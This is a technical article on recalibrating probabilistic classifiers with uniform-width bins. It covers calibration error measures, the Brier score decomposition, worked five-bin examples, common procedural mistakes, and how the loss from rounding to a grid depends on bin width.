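# Recalibrating a predictor on a uniform grid: binned corrections and the choice of bin width

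## Calibration, residuals and squared error

Forecasters, doctors and computer programs often answer yes-or-no questions with a probability, such as the chance that it rains tomorrow or that a patient has a disease. These probabilities are calibrated if they match how often the events happen, so that, for example, events rated at 30 percent occur about 30 percent of the time. Predictors trained on data are often miscalibrated. A common remedy, recalibration, adjusts a predictor's outputs without changing the predictor itself. One of the simplest methods divides the range from 0 to 1 into intervals of equal width, uses labelled examples to compute the average of outcome minus prediction in each interval, and adds it to the predictions there. The main difficulty is choosing the interval width.

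The predictor f gives each input x a score s = f(x) between 0 and 1. The label y is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. The residual is y − s. A forecaster who puts the chance of rain at 0.3 has a residual of 0.7 if it rains and −0.3 if it does not.

A single residual is not very informative, because a forecast strictly between 0 and 1 never equals the label. Averages over many days are more useful. Dawid (1982), in *The Well-Calibrated Bayesian*, takes all the days in a long run of forecasts on which the stated chance of rain was close to some value, and computes the proportion on which it rained. Plotting that proportion against the stated value traces the calibration curve, μ(s) = E[Y given score s], which is the true frequency of label 1 among inputs with score s. Here E is the average over the whole population of inputs, and S and Y are the score and label of an input drawn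 at random. A predictor is perfectly calibrated if μ(s) = s at every score it gives.

Suppose, as Dawid does, that it rains on only 20 percent of the days forecast to have a 30 percent chance of rain. The mean residual on those days is 0.2 × 0.7 + 0.8 × (−0.3) = −0.1, which equals μ(0.3) − 0.3. Adding it to the forecast gives 0.2, the correct frequency. Dawid says this kind of adjustment is often suggested, and cites a 1958 work by the statistician David Cox. At every score, the mean residual equals the calibration curve minus the score, so estimating the corrections is equivalent to estimating the curve.

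### Three ways to measure miscalibration

The gap μ(s) − s varies with the score s, and it can be summarized as one number in several ways. The absolute calibration error is the average size of the gap, E|μ(S) − S|, and "calibration error" without a qualifier means this one. The squared calibration error, E[(μ(S) − S)²], gives more weight to large gaps. The worst-bin error is the largest absolute gap at any value the predictor gives.

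Gupta and Ramdas (2021), in *Distribution-free calibration guarantees for histogram binning without sample splitting*, use a predictor small enough to work through by hand, with only two possible scores.

| Score | Share of inputs | True frequency of label 1 | Mean residual |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.9 | 0.3 | +0.1 |
| 0.8 | 0.1 | 0.6 | −0.2 |

The predictor's absolute calibration error is 0.9 × 0.1 + 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.11. Its squared calibration error is 0.9 × 0.01 + 0.1 × 0.04 = 0.013, with a square root of about 0.114. Its worst-bin error is 0.2. The absolute error is never larger than the root of the squared error, which is never larger than the worst-bin error, so an upper bound on the worst-bin error also bounds the other two. A bound on either of the other two need not hold for the worst bin. Someone who acts only on scores of 0.8 faces an error of 0.2, nearly twice the average, but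 those inputs add only 0.02 to the average because they make up a tenth of the total.

The two groups' residuals have opposite signs and partly cancel, so the mean residual over all inputs is +0.07. Adding 0.07 to every score would improve the large group's score but move the small group's from 0.8 to 0.87, further from its true 0.6, so each score needs its own correction.

### Calibration alone is cheap

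A predictor can have zero error on all three measures and still be worthless. If it rains on one day in five, a forecaster who announces a 20 percent chance every day is perfectly calibrated. More generally, Sun, Song and Hero (2023) point out in *Minimum-Risk Recalibration of Classifiers* that the constant prediction f(x) = E[Y], the base rate, is always perfectly calibrated. DeGroot (1987), in *A Bayesian View of Assessing Uncertainty and Comparing Expert Opinion*, describes two extremes among calibrated experts. The "perfect" forecaster states only 0 or 1 and is always right, while the "useless" forecaster repeats the probability that the client already held. Measures of calibration cannot distinguish the two because both are calibrated.

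The constant forecaster does have to know one number, the base rate. Yates (1982), in *External Correspondence*, gives the example of loan defaults, where a banker would have a fair idea of the usual rate and a layperson would not. But estimating this one frequency takes far fewer labelled examples than estimating a separate correction for every interval. Even a stable base rate is unnecessary, since Dean Foster and Rakesh Vohra proved in 1998 that a forecaster who announces probabilities one after another can guarantee calibration in the long run, whatever the outcomes. Foster and Hart (2023), in *Calibeating*, conclude that nobody should judge expertise by a calibration score.

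Yates also describes a deliberately absurd example of the reverse case. A stock analyst gives one of the forecasts 0, 0.2, 0.4 and so on before each day the market will rise, and one of 0.1, 0.3, 0.5 and so on before every other day. The numbers make no sense as probabilities, but anyone who kept a record of them would soon be able to predict the market perfectly.

### What squared error is made of

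Squared error, E[(Y − S)²], penalises both the useless forecaster and the uncalibrated analyst. Meteorologists call it the Brier score, after Glenn Brier, who introduced it in 1950. To see what goes into it, write Y − S as (Y − μ(S)) + (μ(S) − S) and square the sum. Among inputs that share a score, the second bracket is a fixed number and the first averages to zero, by the definition of μ. The cross term therefore vanishes, leaving

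E[(Y − S)²] = E[(Y − μ(S))²] + E[(μ(S) − S)²].

The first term on the right is the scatter of the labels around the calibration curve. The total variance of the labels consists of that scatter plus the variance of the curve itself, so the scatter equals Var(Y) − Var(μ(S)). Substituting gives the form that Sun and colleagues use:

**E[(Y − S)²] = Var(Y) − Var(μ(S)) + E[(μ(S) − S)²].**

Squared error is label variance, minus sharpness, plus squared calibration error. The label variance is p(1 − p) for an event with base rate p, and no predictor can change it. Sharpness is large when the predictor sorts inputs into groups where the event is common and groups where it is rare. Meteorologists usually call this quantity resolution. CAWCR, an Australian weather and climate research body, uses "sharpness" on its forecast verification page to mean the tendency to predict extreme values, whether or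 not they are right. According to Yates, Frederick Sanders was apparently the first to split squared error into components, in 1963, and Allan Murphy separated out the label variance ten years later.

We can check the formula on the two-value predictor. Its base rate is 0.9 × 0.3 + 0.1 × 0.6 = 0.33, so the label variance is 0.33 × 0.67 = 0.2211. Its sharpness is 0.9 × (0.3 − 0.33)² + 0.1 × (0.6 − 0.33)² = 0.0081. The formula then gives a squared error of 0.2211 − 0.0081 + 0.0130 = 0.2260. Computed directly, the squared error is 0.3 × 0.8² + 0.7 × 0.2² = 0.22 for inputs with score 0.2 and 0.6 × 0.2² + 0.4 × 0.8² = 0.28 for inputs with score 0.8. The average of these two values, weighted by 0.9 and 0.1, is also 0.2260.

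| Predictor | Sharpness | Squared calibration error | Squared error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constant 0.33 | 0 | 0 | 0.2211 |
| Original (0.2 or 0.8) | 0.0081 | 0.0130 | 0.2260 |
| Corrected (0.3 or 0.6) | 0.0081 | 0 | 0.2130 |

The original predictor separates the inputs in a useful way, but its squared error is higher than a constant's because its squared calibration error is larger than its sharpness. Adding the mean residuals brings its squared error below the constant's. The table also illustrates how *Simplifying and generalising Murphy's Brier score decomposition* interprets these two terms. The squared calibration error is the drop in squared error from the original predictor to the corrected one, and the sharpness is the drop from the constant to the corrected predictor.

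Comparing predictors by squared error can be misleading when their label variances differ. Yates imagines two diagnosticians with squared errors of 0.13 and 0.23. Of the first diagnostician's patients, 10 percent had the disease, against 45 percent of the second's, so the label variances are 0.09 and 0.2475. Subtracting label variance from squared error gives +0.04 for the first, who did worse than a constant forecast of the base rate, and −0.0175 for the second, who did better.

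In a tutorial on verifying forecasts, the meteorologists Zhu and Ebert explain that statistical correction can always repair calibration in principle but cannot improve resolution. A correction depends only on the score, so it cannot distinguish two inputs with the same score. It can relabel the groups of inputs that the predictor has formed, or merge some of them. Relabelling preserves sharpness, but merging groups with different true frequencies reduces it.

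### Why the correction comes after training

Training often leaves a predictor miscalibrated. *CalArena* (2026), a large benchmark of correction methods, cites evidence of this in support vector machines, boosted trees and deep neural networks. Part of the reason is that sharpness and calibration are not best at the same point in training. *Rethinking Early Stopping* (2025) describes models that become overconfident on new data while their ability to separate the classes may still be improving. Stopping when the total loss is lowest is therefore a compromise between the two. The paper proposes training for separation alone and correcting calibration afterwards, at which point the correction does not reduce sharpness.

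The fix needs labels that the predictor has not trained on. A decision tree, for example, sorts examples into leaves by a series of questions about their features, and scores each leaf by the fraction of its training examples with label 1. The mean residual in every leaf is therefore zero on the training examples, however wrong the score may be for new inputs. Zadrozny and Elkan (2001), in *Obtaining calibrated probability estimates from decision trees and naive Bayesian classifiers*, measured this effect on a charity's records, where the task was to predict which of some 96,000 past donors would give again. An unpruned tree had a squared error of 0.044 on its training data and 0.051 on the test data. Predicting the base rate for everybody gave 0.048. (These figures are half of those in the paper, which sums the squared error over both classes.)

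The labelled examples are therefore usually divided into a training set, a separate calibration set of n examples for fitting the corrections, and a test set. *Classifier Calibration at Scale* (2026) used this arrangement on a suite of tabular datasets and found that two standard methods, Platt scaling and isotonic regression, can still make strong modern models worse. The decomposition of squared error suggests one possible reason. A correction can reduce squared error by at most the squared calibration error, so when that is already tiny, mistakes in the correction may outweigh the gain.

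### Why scores have to be grouped

Weather forecasters mostly state their probabilities in tenths, so each value soon has hundreds of recorded outcomes. A trained model's scores have many digits, and in a calibration set of several thousand examples hardly any two are equal. When a score s occurs only once, the only evidence about μ(s) is one label, so the estimate is 0 or 1 even if the true frequency is 0.2. Adding each example's residual to its score would reproduce the label, which fits the calibration set perfectly but doesn't help with new inputs.

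Binning pools examples with similar scores. Gupta and Ramdas describe the fixed-width version, with ten bins of width 0.1, in which every score from 0.6 up to 0.7 counts as 0.65. To support pooling, they cite a 2020 theorem by Gupta and other colleagues on methods whose calibration guarantee holds for every distribution of the data. If the guaranteed error shrinks to zero as the calibration set grows, the method must give predictions from a discrete list of values. A method with smooth output needs some assumption about the data to get such a guarantee.

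Once the bins are fixed, the best single prediction for each bin is the average label of its examples. Foster and Hart (2026) show in *Proper Calibeating* that this holds for squared error and every other proper scoring rule. A scoring rule is proper if predicting the true probability minimises the expected loss.

Meteorologists grouped forecasts to assess them long before anyone used bins to correct a classifier. Gupta and Ramdas trace the practice to Miller (1962), in *Statistical Prediction by Discriminant Analysis*, and to Sanders a year later. Diemer (1965), in *Some Notes on Probability Forecasting*, a US Weather Bureau memorandum, reproduced plots of stated probability against observed frequency for forecasters in Salt Lake City and instructors at MIT, with the number of forecasts printed beside each point. In 2001 Zadrozny and Elkan moved from assessing to correcting, using bins to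 adjust the scores of a naive Bayes classifier. Naive Bayes treats the features of an input as independent within each class. Real features tend to be positively correlated, so it counts the same evidence more than once and its scores cluster near 0 and 1, though it ranks examples well. Zadrozny and Elkan sorted the examples by score, divided them into ten bins of equal count rather than equal width, and replaced each score with the fraction of positive examples (donors, in their data) in its bin.

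Binning reduced the squared error on the test data from 0.0506 to 0.0476, just under the base rate's 0.0480. The improvement looks small because only about 5 percent of people gave, and label variance makes up nearly all of the error. The gain in earnings was much larger. Zadrozny and Elkan assumed that the charity would write to a person, at a cost of $0.68, whenever the probability of a gift times its expected size exceeded that cost. The mailing earned $9,531 with the raw scores, $10,560 when everyone got a letter, $12,252 with the base rate and $14,642 with the binned scores. Zadrozny and Elkan used only ten bins so that each frequency was estimated from many examples, and accepted that the corrected scores no longer ranked people within a bin.

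## The recalibration procedure step by step

Zadrozny and Elkan replaced each score with the frequency of label 1 in its bin. Another way to recalibrate on a uniform grid is to round each score and add a correction, an estimate of the error. Both methods give the same predictions, but the corrections also show how far off the predictor was in each part of the range.

Whoever runs the procedure first fixes the number of bins B, without looking at the calibration labels. The bin width is w = 1/B. Bin b runs from (b − 1)w up to bw and has the grid value g_b = (b − ½)w, its midpoint. Fitting then takes three steps:

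1. Assign each calibration example to the bin that contains its score s. The bin number is Bs rounded down, plus one. A score of exactly 1 goes into the last bin.
2. Round the score to the grid value, so that the example's residual is y − g_b.
3. Average the residuals of the n_b examples in each bin to get its correction, c_b = (1/n_b) Σ (y_i − g_b).

For a new input, find the bin that contains its score and predict g_b + c_b. If the sum is below 0 or above 1, clip it to 0 or 1, respectively.

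Programs should compute the bin number by multiplying the score by B rather than dividing it by w. In standard double-precision arithmetic, 0.6/0.2 comes out as 2.9999999999999996, which puts a score of 0.6 in the third of five bins instead of the fourth.

### A five-bin example

Suppose there are 1,000 calibration examples and five bins of width 0.2.

| Scores | Grid value | Examples | With label 1 | Correction | New prediction |
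|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 0.2 | 0.1 | 400 | 24 | −0.04 | 0.06 |
| 0.2 to 0.4 | 0.3 | 250 | 90 | +0.06 | 0.36 |
| 0.4 to 0.6 | 0.5 | 150 | 66 | −0.06 | 0.44 |
| 0.6 to 0.8 | 0.7 | 120 | 72 | −0.10 | 0.60 |
| 0.8 to 1 | 0.9 | 80 | 64 | −0.10 | 0.80 |

In the lowest bin, 24 examples have a residual of 1 − 0.1 = 0.9 and the other 376 have a residual of −0.1. The residuals sum to 21.6 − 37.6 = −16, so the mean residual over the 400 examples is −0.04. A new input with a score of 0.13 falls in this bin, so its score rounds to 0.1 and its prediction is 0.1 − 0.04 = 0.06.

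The average size of the corrections, weighted by each bin's share of the examples, is 0.4 × 0.04 + 0.25 × 0.06 + 0.15 × 0.06 + 0.12 × 0.10 + 0.08 × 0.10 = 0.060. This is the calibration error of the grid values on the calibration set. The original scores may have a different calibration error, because rounding moved each of them by up to 0.1.

### The correction and the label average

The last column of the table is simply the fraction of examples with label 1 in each bin. This is no accident. The grid value is the same for every example in a bin, so it comes out of the average:

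**c_b = (1/n_b) Σ (y_i − g_b) = ȳ_b − g_b, and therefore g_b + c_b = ȳ_b,**

where ȳ_b is the average label in the bin. Using the lower edge of the bin as its grid value, or even 0, would change the corrections but not the predictions. Fitting therefore needs only two running totals per bin, the number of examples and the number with label 1, and new labelled examples can join the totals at any time.

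Theoretical papers often leave out the corrections. For example, *Omnipredictors for Regression and the Approximate Rank of Convex Functions* (2024) gives pseudocode that predicts the average outcome in each grid cell. A companion routine estimates the calibration error from the distances between the cell averages and the grid values, weighted by the number of examples in each cell. The 0.060 above was calculated this way.

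The corrections also remove the squared calibration error of the grid values, which is the weighted average of the squared corrections. In the example, this reduces the squared error on the calibration set by 0.4 × 0.04² + 0.25 × 0.06² + 0.15 × 0.06² + 0.12 × 0.10² + 0.08 × 0.10² = 0.00408, from 0.16280 to 0.15872. The top two bins hold a fifth of the examples but account for about half of the reduction, because their corrections are the largest.

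In *Loss Minimization through the Lens of Outcome Indistinguishability*, Gopalan, Hu and colleagues (2023) prove that, for the whole population, recalibration reduces the mean squared error by at least the square of the absolute calibration error. Here the reduction is at least 0.060² = 0.0036.

This fall is measured from the squared error of the grid values. If the original scores had a lower squared error than the grid values, the gain over the original predictor is smaller, and may even be negative. *Discrimination, Calibration, and Ranking* (2026) makes a similar point about Brier scores computed from binned predictions, which generally differ from the Brier score of the original predictor because binning discards the variation within each bin.

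Gavrilopoulos and Ziegel (2026), in *Uncertainty quantification for expectation-calibrated predictions*, prove that a predictor with a different value in each bin is calibrated on its own calibration data exactly when each value is the average outcome in its bin. They also prove that every procedure that is calibrated on its own calibration data sorts inputs into a finite number of bins. As with the leaves of a decision tree, though, calibration on the fitting data is no evidence of calibration on new inputs.

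### Shifting scores and mixing references

The identity holds because the procedure subtracts a grid value from the label and then adds the same value back. Two similar-looking procedures give different results. To compare them, suppose the scores in the lowest bin cluster near 0 and average 0.05, half the grid value.

| Procedure | Residual measured from | Correction added to | Prediction for a score of 0.03 | Average prediction in the bin |
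|---|---|---|---|---|
| Round, then correct | Grid value | Grid value | 0.06 | 0.06 |
| Shift the score | Original score | Original score | 0.04 | 0.06 |
| Mix the two | Original score | Grid value | 0.11 | 0.11 |

Shifting adds the average of y − s over the bin to every score in the bin, without rounding. Here that average is 0.06 − 0.05 = +0.01. Scores in the same bin keep their order, and the average prediction matches the average label. Before clipping, the squared error on the calibration set is lower than that of the original scores by the weighted average of the squared shifts, so shifting cannot increase it.

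Shifting can leave individual predictions wrong even when their average is right. In the second bin, suppose the scores average 0.3, so the shift is +0.06. If the true frequency is 0.36 at every score in the bin, the shifted predictions run from 0.26 to 0.46, and with evenly spread scores they are off by 0.05 on average. Rounding and correcting gives the right prediction, 0.36, for all of them. But if the true frequency rises in step with the score, from 0.26 to 0.46, the shifted predictions are exact, and predicting 0.36 for the whole bin ignores real differences.

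Within a bin, shifting has lower squared error on the calibration set than rounding when the best-fitting straight line through the labels plotted against the scores has a slope above one half. This is because shifting leaves the variance of y − s and rounding leaves the variance of y, and the variance of y − s is smaller when the covariance of y and s exceeds half the variance of s.

Shifting also produces a continuous range of outputs, so the theorem that Gupta and Ramdas cite rules out a calibration guarantee that holds for every distribution. The shifts can also reverse the order of scores in neighbouring bins. If the scores in the second and third bins average 0.3 and 0.5, their shifts are +0.06 and −0.06, so a score of 0.39 becomes 0.45 while a score of 0.41 becomes 0.35.

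After a shift of −0.04, a score of 0.01 becomes −0.03. Clipping it to 0 reduces the squared error but raises the average prediction, so the mean residual in the bin is no longer zero. Gopalan and colleagues describe the same conflict in a more general setting, where the residuals must be uncorrelated with a collection of functions of the input. They suggest alternating between refitting and clipping, which converges to predictions that satisfy this condition and stay within the allowed range.

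Mixing the two references is usually a mistake. It can happen when someone already has residuals computed from the original scores, averages them by bin and adds the averages to the grid values. The prediction is then g_b + ȳ_b − s̄_b, where s̄_b is the average score in the bin, so it differs from the average label ȳ_b by g_b − s̄_b. In the lowest bin the prediction is 0.11, which is further from the 6 percent of examples with label 1 than the uncorrected grid value of 0.10.

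Since the grid value is the bin's midpoint, this error is at most w/2, or 0.1 in the example. More data does not remove it, because the average score in the bin converges to its population value, which need not be the midpoint. The reverse mistake, measuring residuals from the grid value and adding the correction to the original score, produces an error of the same size in the other direction. Rounding each score to the average score in its bin, instead of the midpoint, removes both errors.

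### Where the grid values lie

*Multicalibration as Boosting for Regression* (Globus-Harris, Harrison and colleagues, 2023) rounds each score to the nearest of the points 0, 1/m, 2/m and so on up to 1. With m = 5 this gives six cells instead of five bins, because the cells around 0 and 1 are half as wide as the others: 0 to 0.1, 0.1 to 0.3, and so on up to 0.9 to 1. Rounding moves a score by at most 0.1 in either scheme, but the groups of examples differ, and so do their averages. The nearest-point grid separates scores below 0.1 from those just above, which could help if many scores are close to 0.

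Grid values of exactly 0 and 1 are risky as predictions because the logarithmic loss, another common proper scoring rule, is infinite if an event happens after a forecast of 0. A bin average is also exactly 0 or 1 if all the labels in the bin are equal.

A score halfway between two grid points needs a tie-breaking rule. *Optimal Recalibration of an Online Predictor* (2026) breaks such ties "arbitrarily but consistently", so that equal scores always end up at the same grid value. If the grid points are the midpoints of bins that include their lower edges, the score goes to the higher grid point.

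### Empty bins and bins with equal predictions

An empty bin has no average label, and computing one would divide zero by zero. In sums over bins, such as the calibration error, *Discrimination, Calibration, and Ranking* counts empty bins as zero. But a new input may still land in an empty bin and need a prediction. *Noisy-Label Calibration with Multiple Unreliable Labels* (2026) allows any value between 0 and 1 there, and its calibration guarantee still holds. The choice usually has little effect, because a bin that received no examples probably covers few inputs. With 1,000 examples, a bin that covers 0.5 percent of the population has less than a 1 percent chance of being empty. A natural default is a correction of zero, which leaves the grid value as the prediction.

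Nearly empty bins can do more harm. If a bin contains three examples and all have label 1, the bin's prediction is 1. *Calibrate Globally, Measure Everywhere* (2026) describes a deployed system that estimates how common certain categories of content are, using ten equal-width bins by default. These bins are easy to implement and stay stable when the system updates its estimates each day. They become unreliable when positives are rare, because many examples have scores near 0 and the higher bins receive too few labels. For those categories, the system starts with small bins of equal counts and merges neighbours until each has enough examples and positives.

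Two bins can also end up with the same prediction. If 54 of the 150 examples in the third bin had label 1, its average would be 0.36, the same as in the second bin. Calibration compares a prediction with the frequency of label 1 among all inputs that receive it, so the two bins would count as one. Gupta and Ramdas show that a bound on the worst-bin error still holds in this case. If the shared prediction is within ε of each bin's true frequency, it is also within ε of any weighted average of those frequencies.

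Their tighter guarantee, for a randomly drawn input, requires different predictions in different bins, so they add a tiny random number to each prediction. They suggest it could be as small as 10⁻²⁰. In double-precision arithmetic, adding a number that small to 0.36 leaves 0.36 unchanged, so in practice it has to be larger.

### Rounding the corrected predictions

The corrected predictions 0.06, 0.36, 0.44, 0.60 and 0.80 are not grid values. Some algorithms round them to the grid again because they run the correction repeatedly and need a fixed list of possible predictions each time. Rounding moves each prediction by up to w/2, so it can add up to w/2 of calibration error.

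In the example, rounding again would undo the procedure. None of the corrections is larger than w/2 = 0.1, so if ties round up, every prediction would return to its original grid value. The calibration error would again be 0.060, and the 0.00408 reduction in squared error would be lost.

The ties are 0.60 and 0.80, which lie exactly halfway between two midpoints. If we round 0.60 down to 0.5 instead, the third and fourth bins share a prediction. Together they hold 270 examples, of which 138 have label 1, a frequency of 0.511. The calibration error then falls from 0.060 to 0.042, but the squared error stays at 0.16280 because merging the bins reduces sharpness by as much as it improves calibration.

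Globus-Harris and colleagues bound how much rounding can increase squared error. If rounding moves a prediction by Δ, the squared error of any one example rises by at most 2|Δ|, which is at most w. They choose a grid fine enough that rounding undoes at most half of the gain they can guarantee from each pass. Rounding a bin average increases the error by much less than this bound, because the cross term vanishes. The squared error on the calibration set then rises by exactly Δ², which is at most w²/4. With w = 0.2, the increase is at most 0.01, compared with a general bound of 0.2.

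*Optimal Recalibration of an Online Predictor* finds that when a forecaster corrects predictions one at a time as labels arrive, rounding to the grid at most doubles the guaranteed bound on calibration error and quadruples the bound on extra squared error.

The simplest solution is to use a finer grid for the output than for the bins. Rounding the predictions to whole percentages adds at most 0.005 to the calibration error, and in the example it changes nothing.

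### Ties and accuracy

After the correction, all 400 inputs in the lowest bin have a prediction of 0.06, so the output no longer ranks them. The correction can also change yes-or-no decisions. Suppose a user predicts label 1 whenever the probability is above 0.5. The third bin contains scores on both sides of 0.5, but all of its inputs now get 0.44, so the user predicts label 0 for all of them, which is correct for 84 of the 150 examples.

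Whether accuracy rises or falls depends on how well the original scores separated the labels within the bin. Suppose 75 of the 150 scores were below 0.5, with 27 positives among them, and the other 75 were above, with 39 positives. The original decisions were correct for 48 + 39 = 87 examples, so the correction results in three fewer correct decisions. If each half had contained 33 positives, the original decisions would have been correct for only 75 examples, and the correction would result in nine more.

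An even number of bins avoids the loss on the calibration set. It makes 0.5 a bin edge, so all inputs in a bin received the same original decision, and the correction reverses that decision only if most of the labels in the bin differ from it.

### Outcomes other than 0 and 1

The labels do not have to be 0 or 1. Globus-Harris and colleagues allow any outcome between 0 and 1, and Gavrilopoulos and Ziegel allow any real number, with motor insurance claims as their case study. A prediction is then calibrated if it equals the average outcome among the inputs that receive it. The procedure still predicts the bin's average outcome, and the squared error still falls by the average squared correction.

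When outcomes can lie outside [0, 1], the grid has to cover the range of the predictor's outputs, and clipping to [0, 1] is inappropriate. A single example can also change the predictions in its bin much more. In a bin of 80 insurance customers, one claim of 10,000 euros raises every customer's prediction by 125 euros.

Gavrilopoulos and Ziegel deal with this by giving an interval around each prediction. They take a range that is likely to contain the new input's outcome, add its lowest value to the bin as one more example, and compute the average. They then do the same with the highest value. For a yes-or-no label the range is 0 to 1, so the top bin in the example gives an interval from 64/81 to 65/81, or 0.790 to 0.802. An empty bin gives an interval from 0 to 1. The interval contains the average the bin would have if the new label were known and included, and that average is a calibrated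 prediction. It is not a confidence interval for the bin's true frequency, which remains much more uncertain with only 80 examples.

With yes-or-no labels, each bin's average lies between 0 and 1, so rounding and correcting never requires clipping. When the labels are themselves estimates, as in *Noisy-Label Calibration with Multiple Unreliable Labels*, the estimated averages can fall outside that range, and the final predictor clips them. If a bin's estimated average is −0.02, the clipped prediction is 0, and a mean residual of −0.02 remains on the calibration data. But the true frequency cannot be negative, so clipping brings the prediction closer to it.

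### Why a fixed grid needs no data for its edges

The edges of a uniform grid depend only on B. Once B is fixed, the labels in each bin are independent draws with the bin's true frequency, so their average is an unbiased estimate of that frequency. The procedure can therefore use every calibration example to estimate the corrections.

The bin averages can be unreliable if someone places the edges after looking at the labels. Take four examples with scores of 0.41, 0.43, 0.47 and 0.49 and labels 0, 0, 1 and 1. An edge at 0.45 produces one bin with an average label of 0 and another with an average label of 1, even if the true frequency is 0.5 throughout. Trying several values of B on the calibration set and keeping the one that fits best carries the same risk.

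Bin edges can safely depend on other data, such as the training set. Setting aside part of the calibration data to place the edges is one way to make them suit the scores, but this can take many examples. Gupta and Ramdas calculate that, for ten equal-count bins with edges placed this way, the existing theory required roughly 17,500 examples to keep the error on a random input to at most 0.1 with probability 90 percent. About 8,000 of those were for the edges, and the total relied on an optimistic guess at one of the constants. Their own analysis shows that equal-count bins don't need the split.

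A fixed grid cannot adapt to the data, so Gavrilopoulos and Ziegel do not expect bins chosen without the calibration data to perform well in practice. In the five-bin example, 400 examples determine the lowest correction and only 80 determine the highest. Collecting more data from the same population would leave that ratio about the same.

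## What rounding scores to a grid loses

With unlimited calibration data, the average label in each bin equals the bin's true frequency, so the corrections are exact. The procedure can still make a predictor worse, but only because of the grid, and we can calculate by how much.

### The change in squared error within a bin

Within one bin, let r(s) = μ(s) − s be the mean residual at score s. The procedure replaces the original prediction s with the bin's true frequency, which is the average of μ(s) over the inputs in the bin.

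Squared error is the scatter of the labels around the calibration curve plus the average squared distance from the prediction to the curve. Rounding changes only the second term. Within a bin, that term is the mean of r² before rounding and the variance of μ(s) afterwards, because the new prediction is the bin's average of μ(s). The squared error therefore changes by Var(μ) minus the mean of r².

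Since μ = s + r, the variance of μ is Var(s) + 2 Cov(s, r) + Var(r). The mean of r² is Var(r) + r̄², where r̄ is the mean of r over the bin. Var(r) cancels, which leaves

**change in squared error = Var(s) + 2 Cov(s, r) − r̄².**

Every mean, variance and covariance here is taken over the inputs in the bin. The change for the whole predictor is the average of the changes in each bin, weighted by the bin's share of the inputs.

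Var(s) is the loss from discarding the differences between scores within a bin. If the residual is the same everywhere in the bin, the true frequency rises by the same amount as the score, so every difference between scores matches a real difference in frequency.

The covariance changes this loss when the scores misstate the differences in true frequency. If the residual rises with the score, the true frequency climbs faster than the scores do, and rounding loses more than Var(s). If the residual falls as the score rises, the scores exaggerate the differences, and rounding loses less. If the true frequency is constant across the bin, Cov(s, r) = −Var(s), the first two terms add up to −Var(s), and rounding helps because it removes meaningless variation.

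The last term, r̄², is the reduction in squared error from correcting the average error in the bin. It is never negative, so the correction never increases the squared error.

Here are three residual patterns in a bin of width 0.1 with evenly spread scores, for which Var(s) = 0.1²/12 = 0.00083.

| Residual in the bin | Var(s) | 2 Cov(s, r) | r̄² | Change in squared error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| +0.05 throughout | 0.00083 | 0 | 0.0025 | −0.0017 |
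| −0.2 in the lower half, +0.2 in the upper half | 0.00083 | +0.0100 | 0 | +0.0108 |
| +0.2 in the lower half, −0.2 in the upper half | 0.00083 | −0.0100 | 0 | −0.0092 |

For evenly spread scores and a constant residual, the procedure lowers squared error when the residual is larger than w/√12, or about 0.29w, where w is the bin width. With bins of width 0.1, the threshold is about 0.029. At a residual of 0.05, the correction then reduces squared error by three times as much as the rounding increases it.

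Rounding increases the error for the pattern in the middle row. Suppose the bin runs from 0.4 to 0.5. Scores below 0.45 then have true frequencies between 0.20 and 0.25, and scores above 0.45 have true frequencies between 0.65 and 0.70. The covariance is 0.2 times the average distance of a score from the middle of the bin, or 0.2 × 0.025 = 0.005. The mean residual is zero, so the procedure makes no correction and predicts 0.45 for every input in the bin. The average squared distance to the calibration curve rises from 0.0400 to 0.0508.

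Bins of width 0.05 would put an edge at 0.45, and separate corrections of −0.2 and +0.2 would then cut the squared error substantially, by 0.0398.

In the last row, the scores rank the inputs in the bin backwards. Giving them all the same prediction removes that order, so the squared error falls even though the correction is again zero.

Meteorologists encountered the same terms when they sorted forecasts into bins. Stephenson, Coelho and Jolliffe point out in *Two Extra Components in the Brier Score Decomposition* that the usual three-part decomposition of the Brier score is exact only when all the forecasts in a bin are equal. Otherwise it needs two more terms, the within-bin variance of the forecasts and twice their within-bin covariance with the outcomes. Replacing each forecast with the average forecast in its bin, with no correction, raises the squared error by the covariance term minus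 the variance term. This difference equals Var(s) + 2 Cov(s, r), the first two terms of the formula above.

The data were 4,928 seasonal forecasts of whether the sea surface at points along the equatorial Pacific would be warmer than normal. The squared error of the original forecasts was 0.19. With a single bin, it would be 0.25, the same as for a constant forecast of 0.5. The within-bin terms were substantial with five or fewer bins.

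Stephenson and colleagues left open whether binning forecasts in this way always raises the squared error. The last row of the table is a counterexample. More generally, the squared error falls whenever the best-fitting line through the calibration curve within the bin has a slope below one half. The same threshold determines whether rounding beats shifting.

### How the loss depends on the bin width

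Narrower bins reduce the loss at a rate that depends on the curve. The next table compares a constant residual with the harmful jump from −0.2 to +0.2. It assumes that scores are evenly spread in the bin and that the jump stays in the middle as the bin narrows. It omits r̄², which is zero for the jump and does not depend on the width for a constant residual.

| Bin width | Loss with a constant residual, w²/12 | Loss with a jump, w²/12 + 0.1w |
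|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.0033 | 0.0233 |
| 0.1 | 0.0008 | 0.0108 |
| 0.05 | 0.0002 | 0.0052 |
| 0.025 | 0.0001 | 0.0026 |

Halving the width divides the loss by four when the residual is constant, but only by about two when there is a jump.

The standard deviation of the scores in a bin is at most w/2, and that of the true frequencies is at most 1/2, so the squared error in the bin can rise by at most w/2 − w²/4.

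The maximum is attainable. Take a bin from 0.45 to 0.55 in which half the inputs score 0.45 and always have label 0, while the other half score 0.55 and always have label 1. The squared error is 0.45² = 0.2025 before rounding. Rounding changes every prediction to 0.5, which raises the squared error by 0.0475 to 0.25. The worst case is therefore linear in the bin width when we assume nothing about the curve.

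Perez-Lebel, Le Morvan and Varoquaux (2022) prove a similar bound in *Beyond Calibration* that depends on the true frequency q of the event in each bin. For bins of equal width w, replacing scores by their bin average raises the squared error by at most the average of w√(q(1 − q)). The term is w/2 for a bin with q = 0.5, but only 0.14w for a bin with q = 0.02. Jumps can therefore do less harm in bins where the event is very rare or nearly certain.

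Faster convergence requires an assumption about the curve. Suppose its slope is never steeper than L, so that μ(s) changes by at most Lw across a bin. A quantity confined to an interval has a variance of at most a quarter of the interval's squared length, so

**rounding loss, measured against the curve ≤ L²w²/4.**

The loss measured against the curve is relative to the best possible correction, which would predict μ(s) at every score s. The increase over the original squared error is smaller, because the original scores also differ from the curve.

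For a perfectly calibrated predictor, L = 1 and the bound is w²/4, or 0.0025 for ten bins. Perez-Lebel and colleagues also derive this case and show that the loss is exactly w²/12 if the scores are evenly spread within each bin.

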